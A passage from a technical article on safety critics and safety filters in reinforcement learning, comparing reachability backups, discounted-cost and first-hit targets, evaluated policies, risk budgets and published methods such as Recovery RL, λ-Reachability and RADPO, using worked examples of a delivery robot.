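| Option | Fisac's discount, average | Fisac's discount, worst outcome | Sign-keeping discount, average | Sign-keeping discount, worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −0.35 | +0.97 | 0.098 | 0.98 |
| Dead end | +0.41 | +0.41 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Puddle | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

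If the critic averages over outcomes, a threshold of 0.2 vetoes the dead end and allows the other two options under either discount. If it uses the worst outcome, the shortcut scores higher than the dead end because its possible fall comes sooner, so no threshold can veto the dead end and allow the shortcut. Using the worst outcome suits a designer who accepts no risk of a fall.

When the backup averages over outcomes, a score of zero means different things under the two discounts. Under the sign-keeping discount, a safe outcome scores 0 and can't offset a bad one, so any chance of failure gives a positive score. However, El-Hajj and colleagues prove their results only for deterministic systems and leave stochastic ones to future work.

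The worst-outcome backup ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million fall scores the same as a one-in-ten fall at the same step. If the model allows arbitrarily strong gusts of wind, the backup predicts a fall from every state where a strong enough gust could cause one. The designer therefore has to limit the disturbance instead of choosing a tolerated probability. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative, and they consider random dynamics a more reasonable setting. But five of the seven methods in their overview that learn without a model of the machine assume no randomness, including the method of Fisac and colleagues.

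### Which version the network actually learns

A paper may define its critic by the worst outcome but train it on something else. Jiang and colleagues, for example, define theirs with the worst disturbance and prove that this backup is a contraction, but their training target uses the recorded next state. A network trained to minimise squared error on such targets learns their average. On data from our shortcut, it would learn about −0.35, not +1.

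A critic can learn the worst outcome only if training searches for it. The formulation of Rao and colleagues, which also builds the task reward into a joint value, includes an adversary that chooses the disturbance after the controller has chosen its action. Randomness that the adversary doesn't control is still averaged inside the maximum. They describe the states on the safe side of zero as those from which the policy keeps the machine safe, in the limit as γ approaches 1, but this is true only if the adversary controls all the uncertainty. If a fall on the shortcut were random and outside the adversary's control, the shortcut would score −0.35 and count as safe.

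Averaging inside the maximum can also hide a later risk if the robot has a near miss first. Suppose the robot is passing a pillar with 10 centimetres of clearance, so h = −0.1, and then has a 10 per cent chance of falling. The average next value is −0.35, and the maximum of −0.1 and −0.35 is −0.1. The score stays at −0.1 for any risk of a fall from zero to about 27 per cent. If we instead record the worst margin of each run and then average, we get 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−0.1) = +0.01, which is above zero. So this backup does not compute the expected worst violation, even with a perfect critic and no discount.

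Training on single recorded steps gives another answer, because it takes the maximum first and the average afterwards. If either the fall or a safe state immediately follows the pillar, the network learns +0.01. If the robot first spends one more step in the same uncertain situation, the next value is −0.35 in every recording, and the network learns −0.1. The learned value therefore depends on when chance decides the outcome. The convergence proof of Rao and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that each training target is correct on average, which a single sampled next state doesn't ensure.

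To predict the true expected worst margin, a designer can add the worst margin so far to the critic's input and score each run only at its end. The simpler backup is usually adequate for a machine with little randomness, but designers still shouldn't describe its zero as a guarantee.

### With a 0/1 flag, the difference disappears

Many systems have only a failure flag. For these systems, a max backup that averages inside the maximum does not improve on the first-hit backup described earlier, because the two are the same.

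Replacing h with the flag I, which is 0 or 1, shows this. All values then lie between 0 and 1, because each backup gives a result in that range whenever the next values are in it. This leaves two cases to check, I = 0 and I = 1.

| Backup | Before failure, I = 0 | At failure, I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First-hit | γ × average next Q | 1 |
| Fisac's discount | γ × max(0, average next Q) = γ × average next Q | (1 − γ) + γ × max(1, average next Q) = 1 |
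| Sign-keeping discount | max(0, γ × average next Q) = γ × average next Q | max(1, γ × average next Q) = 1 |

The three backups agree in every state, and each is a contraction, so they have the same fixed point. When the safety signal is a binary flag, the worst future violation is the same quantity as the discounted probability of failure.

The max backup treats failure as absorbing without any extra handling. Nothing after the first failure can raise the score above 1, even if the sensor keeps detecting a fall while the robot lies on the floor.

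A signed margin with only two levels adds nothing either. If h is −m before failure and d from then on, Fisac's backup with averaging gives

Q = −m + (m + d) × first-hit value

For the dead end, −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.605 = +0.41, as before. The same formula converts a threshold of 0.1 on the first-hit value to −0.35 on the max critic, and a threshold of zero on the max critic to one third on the first-hit value. With γ = 0.99, the earlier bound, ε/γᴴ, means that an action that passes the zero threshold may have up to a 37 per cent chance of a fall within 10 steps, and up to 55 per cent within 50.

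### What a graded margin adds

The max backup gives new information only when the margin varies among safe states. For example, the distance to the wall differs between the two corridors, while a violation flag is 0 in both. With a distance margin, the critic can learn from runs without violations. Its threshold can also have a physical unit. Without a discount, ε = −0.1 rules out any route that brings the robot within 10 centimetres of a wall.

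Discounting also weakens that meaning. Under Fisac's discount at γ = 0.99, the corridor that narrows to 5 centimetres scores above −0.1 only when the narrow point is at most 11 steps away. The designer has to check that the robot can still turn back at that distance.

Graded margins also cause a problem once the robot has crossed the threshold. The maximum includes the present margin, so no action can score lower than h(s). When the robot stands in the puddle, h is +0.1, and driving out at once scores the same +0.1 as staying there forever. A filter with a threshold of zero vetoes both, and a fallback that picks the lowest score may leave the robot there. With ε = −0.2, the filter vetoes every action, even those that move the robot away from a wall, as soon as it is within 20 centimetres of the wall.

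Reading the margin at the next state helps if one step is enough to get out:

Q(s,a) = max(h(s′), Q(s′,a′))

Leaving the puddle then scores −0.5 and staying scores +0.1. If getting out takes two steps, both actions score +0.1 again. Ganai and colleagues list returning to safety after a violation as an open challenge and suggest combining reachability with other kinds of safety function. A simpler remedy is to give the fallback a second score for recovery, such as the discounted cost of the remaining violation, which is lower the sooner the robot gets out.

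## Choosing whose future behaviour the critic predicts

Every backup so far contains Q(s′,a′), the score of the next action, and the designer has to decide which policy picks a′. Changing this policy, called the evaluated policy, can move a score from 0 to 1 even when the formula stays the same.

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction where our robot can turn into the dead end or drive through the puddle. The task policy prefers the dead end. Only falls count as failures, and the critic predicts the undiscounted probability of a fall. The table gives the score for entering the corridor.

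| Evaluated policy | Score | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without the filter | 1 | The robot will stay safe even if the filter never steps in |
| Task policy with the filter | 0 | The robot will stay safe while the filter is running |
| Recovery policy | 0 if it picks the puddle, 1 if it picks the dead end | This recovery policy can still keep the robot safe |
| Safest possible behaviour | 0 | Some behaviour can still keep the robot safe |

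At ε = 0.1, the filter keeps the robot out of the corridor if the critic predicts the behaviour of the unfiltered task policy, although the filter could have stopped the robot at the junction. If the critic instead predicts the safest behaviour, the filter lets the robot in, even if nobody has trained a policy that behaves that way.

### Evaluating the task policy without its filter

A critic for the unfiltered policy is cautious, but its threshold has a clear meaning. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues prove this in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) for a language model, which writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their critic predicts the probability that the unfiltered model will finish with a safe response. The filter removes every token for which this probability is below c, so the danger threshold is ε = 1 − c.

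They show that filtering cannot lower the probability of a safe finish. The unfiltered model's probability is an average over its possible next tokens, and removing the tokens that score below c can't lower that average. The same applies at every later token. With an exact critic, the filtered model's risk is at most ε at every point it reaches, provided that at least one token always passes. The same argument applies to a robot whose critic predicts the undiscounted probability of failure.

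However, the filter also blocks some behaviour that would have ended well. If the unfiltered model is safe with probability p on a given prompt, the filter interferes with at most a share c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p of its safe responses. For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this bound is 11 per cent. For the same p and c = 0.9, it is 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

### Assuming the safest behaviour

*FAITH* takes the opposite approach. It uses Fisac's backup, but a second network, the backup actor, chooses the next action. Training pushes this actor towards the actions with the lowest danger scores, so the critic's scores approximate the danger under the safest possible behaviour.

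This works well when outcomes are certain, as *FAITH* assumes. If an exact, undiscounted critic passes an action at a threshold of zero, some continuation avoids every violation. The next state then also has at least one action that passes, so a filter that checks every step will always have a passing action available and will keep the robot safe forever.

That reasoning fails once the filter tolerates some risk. Suppose the robot's job involves crossing a wet landing beside the stairwell 50 times. Each crossing carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall, and the robot can wait safely instead. A critic that assumes the safest behaviour supposes that the robot will make one crossing and then wait forever:

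Q(cross) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

At ε = 0.1 the crossing is allowed. The robot then faces the same choice with the same score, so it crosses again. The probability of a fall is 0.40 over 10 crossings and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92 over 50. A critic that evaluated the robot's actual behaviour would have predicted 0.92 at the start. This example involves no discounting, so raising γ would not help.

Shields are filters computed from a model of the environment, and many have this property. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its shield ignores risk taken before the current state, because tracking it would make the calculation harder. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise assumes the agent will take the safest actions afterwards and ignores past risk.

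Some filters compare an action with a safer alternative instead of using an absolute limit. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) blocks an action if it raises the probability of a violation more than δ above the lowest achievable. Wagener and colleagues compare the action with a fixed backup policy. Inside the dead end, where every action scores 1, an absolute threshold blocks every action without making the agent any safer, while a relative threshold lets the task policy act. But each crossing adds 5 per cent, so a relative threshold of 0.1 also allows all 50 crossings. Wagener and colleagues' safety result therefore depends on keeping the extra risk per step close to zero.

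### Carrying a risk budget

To limit the total risk, the filter has to account for risk already taken. *RECREG* (2026) sets a limit ε_t for each step t. The filter allows the task policy's action only if taking it and then following the recovery policy fails with probability below ε_t. If these limits add up to at most ε over the run, the total failure probability is at most ε. Splitting a total limit of 0.1 evenly over 50 steps gives 0.002 per step, which forbids every crossing.

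A budget that travels with the robot is less wasteful. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the remaining permitted risk to the state, and *ProSh* (2025) does the same with expected discounted cost. After each step, the average of the new budgets has to match the old budget, at least approximately. With a budget of 0.1, one crossing leaves a surviving robot with b, where

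0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × b = 0.1

so b = 0.053. That pays for one more crossing and leaves 0.003, so the filter forbids a third. The total risk is 0.0975, just within the limit.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tracks how much more risk the choices so far have added than the safest policy would have. Its optimistic shield allows every proposed action until this extra risk exceeds the allowance, while its pessimistic shield restricts the policy at first and relaxes once enough safety has accumulated. In all these methods, the same action in the same state can be allowed early in a run and blocked later, so a critic whose only inputs are the state and action can't reproduce them.

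### SQRL and the problem of old data

Srinivasan and colleagues chose to evaluate the task policy with its filter to keep the critic from becoming too pessimistic. A critic needs examples of failure, and most of these come from early in training, when the policy often acts unsafely. They argue that a critic trained on all the data would overestimate the danger of safe actions that were followed by unsafe ones.

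For example, suppose a careful step led to a fall in 40 per cent of early runs but 2 per cent of recent ones. If half the data come from each period, the critic learns a risk of 0.21, and a filter with ε = 0.1 vetoes the step even though its present risk is 0.02.

One remedy is to collect the critic's data with the filter switched on, so that filtered behaviour follows each recorded action. This approach also gives the critic a smaller store of recent runs, separate from the large store used to train the task policy.

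The problem depends on where the backup gets a′. Srinivasan and colleagues' training formula takes it from the recorded sequence, so in old data a′ is the old policy's choice. If the program instead gets a new action from the current policy at s′, the old data supplies only the transition from s to s′ under action a, which holds whichever policy chose a. Old data may still lack some states and actions, but it no longer changes which policy the critic evaluates.

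Even with the remedy, the critic's predictions only loosely match the deployed robot's behaviour. During pre-training, the program picks actions that score just below ε, to teach the critic where the boundary lies. On the final task, it favours actions that are most probable under the policy, which may be safer. The published pseudocode for that task also updates the policy but not the critic, so the critic's scores still describe the filtered policies from pre-training.

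### Which policy Recovery RL evaluates

The critic in Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, evaluates a composite policy rather than the recovery policy alone. The composite policy uses the task policy's action when that action passes the safety check and the recovery policy's action when it doesn't. The critic's training target draws the next action from this composite policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues explain that they train on the composite policy's data because the task policy never acts unfiltered.

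A low score therefore means that the robot will probably stay safe with the whole system running, at least over the short horizon set by the discounts of 0.5 to 0.85. A reviewer can check an implementation by looking at how it computes a′. The code has to draw an action from the task policy at s′, score it, and replace it with a recovery action if the score is above ε. Without that replacement, the critic evaluates the unfiltered task policy, and its scores will usually be higher.

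Before the task begins, the critic and recovery policy learn from recordings that include violations, such as a robot driving at the nearest obstacle. In simulation, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about 3 times as many on a physical surgical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and ε for Recovery RL and reused the values for the other methods, although a threshold that suits one composite policy may not suit a different filter. The comparison may therefore favour Recovery RL.

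They also recorded which policy was in control when violations happened. When a simulated arm had to pull a block out from among others, the recovery policy was already active in 95 to 98 per cent of violations. The critic had flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak. On the physical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

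### When the threshold changes the score

Evaluating the filtered policy is circular because the scores determine which actions the filter allows, and the allowed actions determine the scores. On the wet landing, suppose the job never ends and the task policy always proposes crossing. If the filter forbids crossing, the robot will wait from the next step on, so a single crossing scores 0.05 and the filter should allow it at ε = 0.1. If the filter allows crossing, the robot crosses until it falls, so crossing scores 1 and the filter should forbid it. In both cases, the scores contradict the rule that produced them. Discounting at γ = 0.99 changes the scores to about 0.05 and 0.83, so the contradiction remains.

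The loop doesn't arise with the unfiltered task policy, a fixed recovery policy or the safest possible behaviour, because none of these depends on ε.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same trouble in an example with two policies. An agent loses one point per step, so it wants the episode to end soon, but its probability of failure must not exceed 0.85. It can go left, which is quicker and riskier, or right. Its moves go the wrong way 30 per cent of the time, so it may return to the same choice later. The failure probability of each move depends on what the agent does on those later visits:

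| Policy on later visits | Left now | Right now |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Left | 0.89 | 0.73 |

If the agent starts with "always right", left scores 0.82 and passes, so the agent switches to the quicker route. Under "always left", left scores 0.89 and fails, so the agent switches back. Left then scores 0.82 again, and the switching never ends. More training can't stop it, because the scores in the table are already exact.

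Their remedy is to keep an action forbidden once it fails a check at any horizon. The program first checks the probability of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on any later policy. It builds a policy from the actions that pass, checks the probability of failing within two steps under that policy, and continues to longer horizons. The set of allowed actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. On the landing, crossing has a failure probability of 0.05 within one step, 0.0975 within two and 0.143 within three, so at ε = 0.1 the filter permanently bans it at the third check. This is stricter than necessary, since two crossings would have stayed within the limit.

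Lee and colleagues tested both approaches on a small grid with a cliff, where half of all moves go in a random direction. Over a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, the ordinary method kept switching and often rated its policy safe when it wasn't. The recursive method settled and stayed within the limit. The test used a known model and a complete table, and thresholds near 0.8 are far higher than most robots would use. Even so, Lee and colleagues warn that well-chosen training settings can make the switching look like ordinary noise. If a safety score keeps crossing ε late in training, a useful check is to freeze the filter and see whether the movement stops.

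### Learning at two speeds

The joint operator of Rao and colleagues has a similar loop. Its safety critic evaluates the current policy, and that policy chooses its actions using a joint value that depends on the safety critic. Apart from a small term for the present step, and with our sign for the safety score, the joint value is

smaller of (expected future reward, −K × safety score)

where K is a scaling factor. Suppose a safe route offers a reward of 10 and has a safety score of −0.5, while the dead end offers 20 and scores +0.41. With K = 100, the safe route is worth 10 and the dead end −41, so the policy takes the safe route. With K = 10, the safe route is worth only 5, and so is another equally safe route with a reward of 8. The policy can then no longer tell which is better, so K has to be large.

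The safety backup is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and the joint backup is a contraction when the safety critic is fixed, so each converges under that condition. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the policy to a different action with a very different safety score.

Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety critic quickly and the joint value slowly, with the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one shrinking to zero. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to track it. Where two actions tie and the policy may switch between them, the proof analyses the average effect of the possible safety scores.

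Their convergence proof covers a finite table of states, and its assumptions are demanding:

- Training targets are correct on average, which the previous section showed is doubtful when a single sampled next state enters a maximum.
- The safety critic keeps giving clearly unsafe scores to actions that could leave the region where safety is possible.
- Learning starts close to a joint value that already separates safe actions from unsafe ones.
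- K is large enough. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and safe policies whose scores never rise above −0.5, their formula requires K of about 202. If the scores may reach −0.05, it requires about 2,020.

The proof shows that a policy that starts out nearly safe becomes safe and then improves at its task, but not that learning from scratch will find a safe policy.

The proof doesn't cover JointSAC, the neural network version, and the designer has to tune K by hand. Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC on 11 simulated movement tasks with an adversary pushing the robot, using 1,500 test episodes per task. Its average cost per episode was at most 0.03 on any task and rounded to zero on seven. A separate safety filter also had zero cost on seven tasks, but its cost reached 0.35 on another. JointSAC earned more reward than the filter on ten tasks (for example, 3,267 versus 1,170 on a one-legged hopper).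 These results support learning the two values together, but they don't isolate the effect of the two speeds.

### Whether a filter lowers final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a separate filter need not reduce reward, though the hopper result might suggest otherwise. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the machine out of the largest region where it can be kept safe for ever. The task policy trains with the filter switched on, as if the filter were part of the environment.

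The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter doesn't change, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. No filtered policy can earn more, because it also executes only safe actions. The highest reward achievable with the filter is therefore the highest any safe policy can earn, and an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary problems will also find the best policy with the filter in place.

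The theorem assumes that every run starts inside the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. "Safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero. A perfect filter in this sense blocks our robot's shortcut, so the theorem provides no guarantee for a user who would accept a 10 per cent risk for a faster delivery.

A perfect filter needs a critic that predicts the outcome of the safest possible behaviour. A critic for a weak recovery policy approves a smaller region, and a critic for the unfiltered task policy may block the corridor to the junction. Either critic can rule out the best safe route, in which case the filter lowers performance.

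Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on two tasks with a simulated car. The first simulates each proposed action followed by the fallback, and passes the action only if the car stops safely. It allowed no violations in training. The second uses only the learned safety value, and allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered learning or a standard constrained method. Final reward with both filters was at least as high as with the comparison methods. On a humanoid robot walking near a protected area, *FAITH* kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward with a safety rate of 99.95 per cent.

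The same filter has to stay in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, calls this critical because the task policy learns to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. A filter that keeps learning breaks the assumption that the environment is fixed. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge this for Recovery RL, whose filter can change even within an episode. When they stopped updating the critic and recovery policy after pre-training, performance fell much less than when they skipped pre-training. The loss from freezing a well-trained filter may therefore be acceptable, since the threshold then keeps the same meaning while the task policy learns.

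## Training the three targets, and what comparisons between them found

The choice of target also affects how closely a neural network can approximate the fixed point from noisy training values in a limited number of updates.

### Fitting a probability, a sum and a maximum

A failure probability or first-hit value lies between 0 and 1. The designer can build these limits into the network's last layer and train it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification. If the backup gives the training value y, the loss is

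−y × log Q − (1 − y) × log(1 − Q)

The value y can be any number from 0 to 1. Simsir and colleagues train their first-hit critic this way. They prove that the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the training values, which is the value the backup defines.

Squared error has the same best prediction as cross-entropy but corrects confident mistakes more slowly. Suppose the critic predicts 0.01 for a state and the training value is 1. The correction to the last layer's raw output is proportional to 0.99 with cross-entropy and about 0.02 with squared error. Cross-entropy also gives more weight to errors near zero, where designers usually set thresholds. Predicting 0.002 when the true probability is 0.001 adds about 150 times as much expected loss as predicting 0.501 when it is 0.500.

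A discounted cost is harder to keep in range. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the true value lies between 0 and 100, but an ordinary network can output any number. Simsir and colleagues saw a cost critic's output fall to about −800 in one of their comparison algorithms, and the reward collapsed with it. Training pushed the policy towards actions with low predicted costs, including those whose costs the critic underestimated, and the backup then copied the underestimates to earlier states. They prevented this by keeping the critic's output at or above zero.

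Prediction errors on large costs can also be bigger than small costs. When a fall costs 100, the dead end scores 60.5 and the puddle 2.94, so a 5 per cent error on the dead end is larger than the puddle's score.

With the max backup, random errors push scores up. Suppose the true score and the present margin in the patrol rooms are both −0.5, and each estimate of the next value is randomly 0.2 too high or too low. The maximum keeps the high estimates but replaces any estimate below −0.5 with −0.5. With Fisac's discount at γ = 0.99, the score settles near −0.30.

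Chen and colleagues counter this by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates in the backup. They also start both critics at −2, below the usual margins, because a false alarm present at the start could sustain itself. However, the lower estimate of danger is the less cautious one, so using it delays the warning further if the critics already underestimate the danger.

Small violations cause another difficulty, because their margins are barely above zero. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, *Safe Score Matching* replaces every positive margin with 0.5, which leaves the boundary at zero. If the margin is −0.5 while the robot is safe and +0.01 when it speeds, Fisac's discount at γ = 0.99 gives a positive score only one step before the violation. Replacing 0.01 with 0.5 makes the score positive up to 68 steps before, but the score no longer distinguishes mild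 speeding from severe speeding.

### Passing a failure back to earlier steps

For all three targets, a one-step backup copies information from a state to the state just before it. In the dead end, information about the fall at step 50 has to pass through 50 backups before it affects the score at step 0.

Starting with a small γ and raising it gradually can make training easier. At γ = 0.9 the critic only has to learn about danger a few steps ahead, and errors shrink quickly. But each increase also changes the prediction target. As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the dead end's first-hit value goes from 0.005 to 0.605, and its score under Fisac's discount goes from −0.49 to +0.41. The designer therefore has to continue training after the last increase before choosing ε. With a cost critic, the largest possible score also grows from 10 to 100, so any penalty based on it needs rescaling. Pan and colleagues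 instead keep γ fixed and correct the critic's output afterwards, as described earlier.

Another way is to use several recorded steps in each update:

| Target | Training value from n recorded steps |
|---|---|
| First-hit value | γʲ if the first failure comes at step j, before step n; otherwise γⁿ × Q at step n |
| Discounted cost | c₀ + γc₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × Q at step n |
| Worst violation, no discount | The largest of h₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁ and Q at step n |

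With n = 10, information about the fall takes 5 backups to reach the start of the dead end. If n covers the whole run, the critic learns directly from the outcome without using its own estimates. But the designer then has to wait for the run to end, and a single outcome can be very noisy.

Longer look-aheads also make the critic depend on the behaviour in the recording. Even if the current policy supplies the last action, a ten-step backup includes nine actions after the first that were chosen by the policy that made the recording. Using old data therefore brings back the problem that Srinivasan and colleagues tried to avoid.

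### λ-Reachability: a random look-ahead

*λ-Reachability*, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, applies this idea to the worst future violation. It computes each training value as follows:

1. Starting from a recorded state, choose a random number of steps n. After each step, the look-ahead continues with probability λ and stops with probability 1 − λ.
2. Find the largest margin among those n steps.
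3. With probability δⁿ, compare it with the critic's own estimate for the state that follows, and keep the larger. Otherwise, ignore the critic's estimate.

Both λ and δ are set to 0.99. The average look-ahead is 1/(1 − λ) = 100 steps, or about 69 when each look-ahead is limited to 200 steps.

This backup is also a contraction. The recorded margins don't depend on the critic, so two sets of guesses can give different results only when the backup uses the critic's own estimate, which happens with probability δⁿ. Each backup therefore multiplies the gap between them by at most the average of δⁿ, which works out as

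(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

With both settings at 0.99 and no cap, this is 0.497, so each exact backup roughly halves the error. Reducing the error to a hundredth takes 7 backups, compared with about 460 one-step backups with γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues also prove that the fixed point approaches the true worst margin as λ approaches 1. With Fisac's discount, moving γ towards 1 makes the fixed point more accurate but slows convergence. Raising λ improves both, but each update then needs a longer recording.

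For λ below 1, the method also has a different fixed point from Fisac's backup. Suppose the margin is −m until a certain failure k steps ahead, when it becomes d. If λ = δ, solving the backup gives

Q = −m + (m + d) × λᵏ × (1 + k(1 − λ))

The dead end then scores +0.86, compared with +0.41 under Fisac's discount at γ = 0.99, so a better result could come from faster learning, weaker discounting or both.

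### The simulated humanoid

Chen and colleagues first trained a walking policy for a simulated humanoid, then recorded 2,048 copies of the robot for 1,000 steps each. Random disturbances pushed the robots towards failure. The critics learned to score states, not actions, so they could be used to warn of danger but not yet to choose between proposed actions.

One comparison critic used Fisac's one-step backup, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. Another, the supervised critic, was trained directly to predict the largest margin in the rest of each recorded episode. The table shows the results on flat ground. Warning time is the share of the time before a violation during which the critic had already raised the alarm. A missed state is one that the critic scored as safe but that led to a violation. The dead-end column gives the exact score each method would reach on our example, without the cap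 on look-ahead.

| Method | Dead end, exact score | Warning time | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, γ raised to 0.99 | +0.41 | 22.05% | 49.31% |
| λ = 0 | +0.41 | 26.39% | 47.42% |
| λ = 0.5 | +0.42 | 56.52% | 31.91% |
| λ = 0.95 | +0.60 | 99.97% | 0.38% |
| λ = 0.99 | +0.86 | 99.98% | 0.21% |
| Supervised | +1 | 99.99% | 0.09% |

The gap was similar in the harder tasks. On slopes and stairs, λ = 0.99 gave 97.92 per cent of the possible warning time, and the one-step baseline gave 21.94 per cent. When balls flew at the robot, the figures were 99.40 and 22.61 per cent.

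A critic that always predicted danger would score perfectly on both measures. The mean squared error rules that out on flat ground, where it was 0.09 for λ = 0.99 and 1.04 for the baseline. An average error can hide what happens near the threshold, and it was less informative in the ball task, where it fell only from 0.18 to 0.13 while the share of missed states fell from 60.47 to 6.12 per cent.

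### Was the baseline trained for long enough?

Each critic in the simulation experiments was trained for only 2,000 steps, with 256 states per step. That makes 512,000 draws from about 2 million recorded states, so each critic was trained on less than a third of the data.

A second delay comes from the target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the next value in the backup. Every 10 training steps, this copy moved 5 per cent of the way towards the current critic, so it took about 200 training steps to absorb most of a change. With a one-step critic, this delay repeats for each step between a state and the fall, so in 2,000 training steps information about the fall would travel back only about ten steps. This is a rough estimate, because a network also generalises between similar states.

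The results with different values of λ support this explanation. At λ = 0, the method is Fisac's backup with γ = δ = 0.99, which takes the larger of the present margin and the next value with probability 0.99, and the present margin otherwise. (Chen and colleagues describe it as the version with γ = 1, but that would require δ = 1.) This version did about as badly as the baseline, so gradually raising γ was not the main problem. Raising λ to 0.5 hardly changes the exact score of a distant failure, but it doubles the average look-ahead from one step to two, and the warning time also roughly doubled.

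The supervised critic succeeded with the same number of training steps, so the network and data were good enough to learn the worst future margin. The short training therefore probably explains much of the baseline's failure. Discounting may explain some of the rest. If the margin is −1 while the robot stands and +1 when it falls, even an exact critic with γ = 0.99 warns at most 68 steps ahead. Training the one-step critic for 20,000 steps or more would help separate the two causes. Repeating the training with different random seeds would also help, since the published settings list only one.

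A designer with a small training budget should still use more than one recorded step. The look-ahead needn't be very long. Capping it at 50 steps left the flat-ground result at 99.98 per cent.

### On the physical robot

For the hardware tests, the critics trained in simulation for 10,000 steps. They then scored recordings of people pushing a real humanoid or throwing balls at it.

| Method | Pushes: warning time | Pushes: missed | Balls: warning time | Balls: missed |
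|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, γ raised to 0.99 | 62.07% | 45.21% | 13.52% | 72.20% |
| λ = 0 | 74.25% | 31.80% | 41.29% | 53.99% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84.26% | 18.77% | 48.78% | 48.35% |
| λ = 0.99 | 80.91% | 20.31% | 73.59% | 30.54% |
| Supervised | 84.42% | 19.92% | 79.63% | 23.21% |

The gap in warning time between λ = 0.99 and the baseline was 78 percentage points in simulation, 60 with balls, and 19 when people pushed the robot.

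*λ-Reachability* also used two networks and three extra loss terms, including one that trained the sign of the score directly, while the baseline used one network and plain squared error. The version with λ = 0 presumably kept these additions. Like the baseline, it looks only one step ahead, but with balls it gave 41.29 per cent of the possible warning time, against the baseline's 13.52. So almost half of the 60-point gap may come from the additions. In simulation, without the extra loss terms, the two one-step methods were within about 4 points of each other.

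A long look-ahead was not always best on the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in the robot's own sensors made its falls hard to predict far in advance, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls accurately. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time between a disturbance and a failure.

### First-hit value against discounted cost

*λ-Reachability* compares ways to learn one target, the worst future violation. Simsir and colleagues compare different targets in an October 2026 study of their method, RADPO. At each step, RADPO subtracts a penalty from the reward rather than vetoing actions. The penalty is proportional to the first-hit value of the next state, and a multiplier raises it when the total cost per episode exceeds a budget of 25 and lowers it when the cost is below that.

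In one experiment, they replaced the first-hit critic with a discounted-cost critic and kept the rest of the method. Cost values are usually larger, so they rescaled the penalty to keep its average size the same. Otherwise, the experiment could simply have compared a strong penalty with a weak one.

| Task | First-hit critic compared with cost critic |
|---|---|
| A car drives to goals among hazard zones | Higher reward and fewer violations |
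| A simple robot circles between two boundaries | Similar final reward, fewer violations late in training |
| A two-legged runner has a speed limit | Lowest cost of the versions tested, but lower peak reward |

On the driving task, another version penalised only the cost of the current step. It earned more reward but stayed over budget, which suggests that predicting violations helped the agent avoid them.

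Simsir and colleagues expect the first-hit signal to help most when danger is local and avoidable, such as an obstacle the car can steer around. They expect less benefit when unsafe behaviour lasts for many steps, as with speeding, because the accumulated cost already gives a strong signal. They also expect less benefit when safety conflicts directly with reward. The results fit this account, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

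Duration may matter because it changes a violation's discounted cost but not its first-hit value. At γ = 0.9, the discount RADPO uses for its first-hit critic, a violation that lasts 10 steps has 6.5 times the discounted cost of one that lasts a single step. After the average penalty is matched, the cost critic therefore penalises the approach to a short violation less than the first-hit critic does, and the approach to a long one more.

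RADPO still accounts for repeated violations, because its reward critic adds up the penalties from every step. Simsir and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this sum. With their discounts of 0.9 for safety and 0.99 for reward, it is between 1 and 11 times the discounted number of future violations. The multiplier also responds to the original costs. A veto based on a single first-hit score has neither safeguard.

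Changing the target also changed how the critic was trained. A discounted cost can exceed 1, so the cost critic can't use the same output limits and cross-entropy loss. Part of the advantage may come from an easier fitting problem. In a separate test, raising the discount made the first-hit version more cautious, especially for the runner.

RADPO's critic scores only the state, so its backup has no next action to replace with one from the current policy. When the critic learns from old recordings, its predictions therefore reflect a mixture of old and current policies. Simsir and colleagues accept this error because old recordings contain violations that become rare as the policy improves.

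### Worst violation against discounted cost: RCRL

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared a critic that predicts the worst future violation with one that predicts discounted cost. Its method, RCRL, uses Fisac's backup for the current policy. From states where that policy can stay safe, RCRL maximises reward while keeping the predicted worst margin at or below zero. From states where failure is unavoidable, it trains the policy only to reduce the worst violation.

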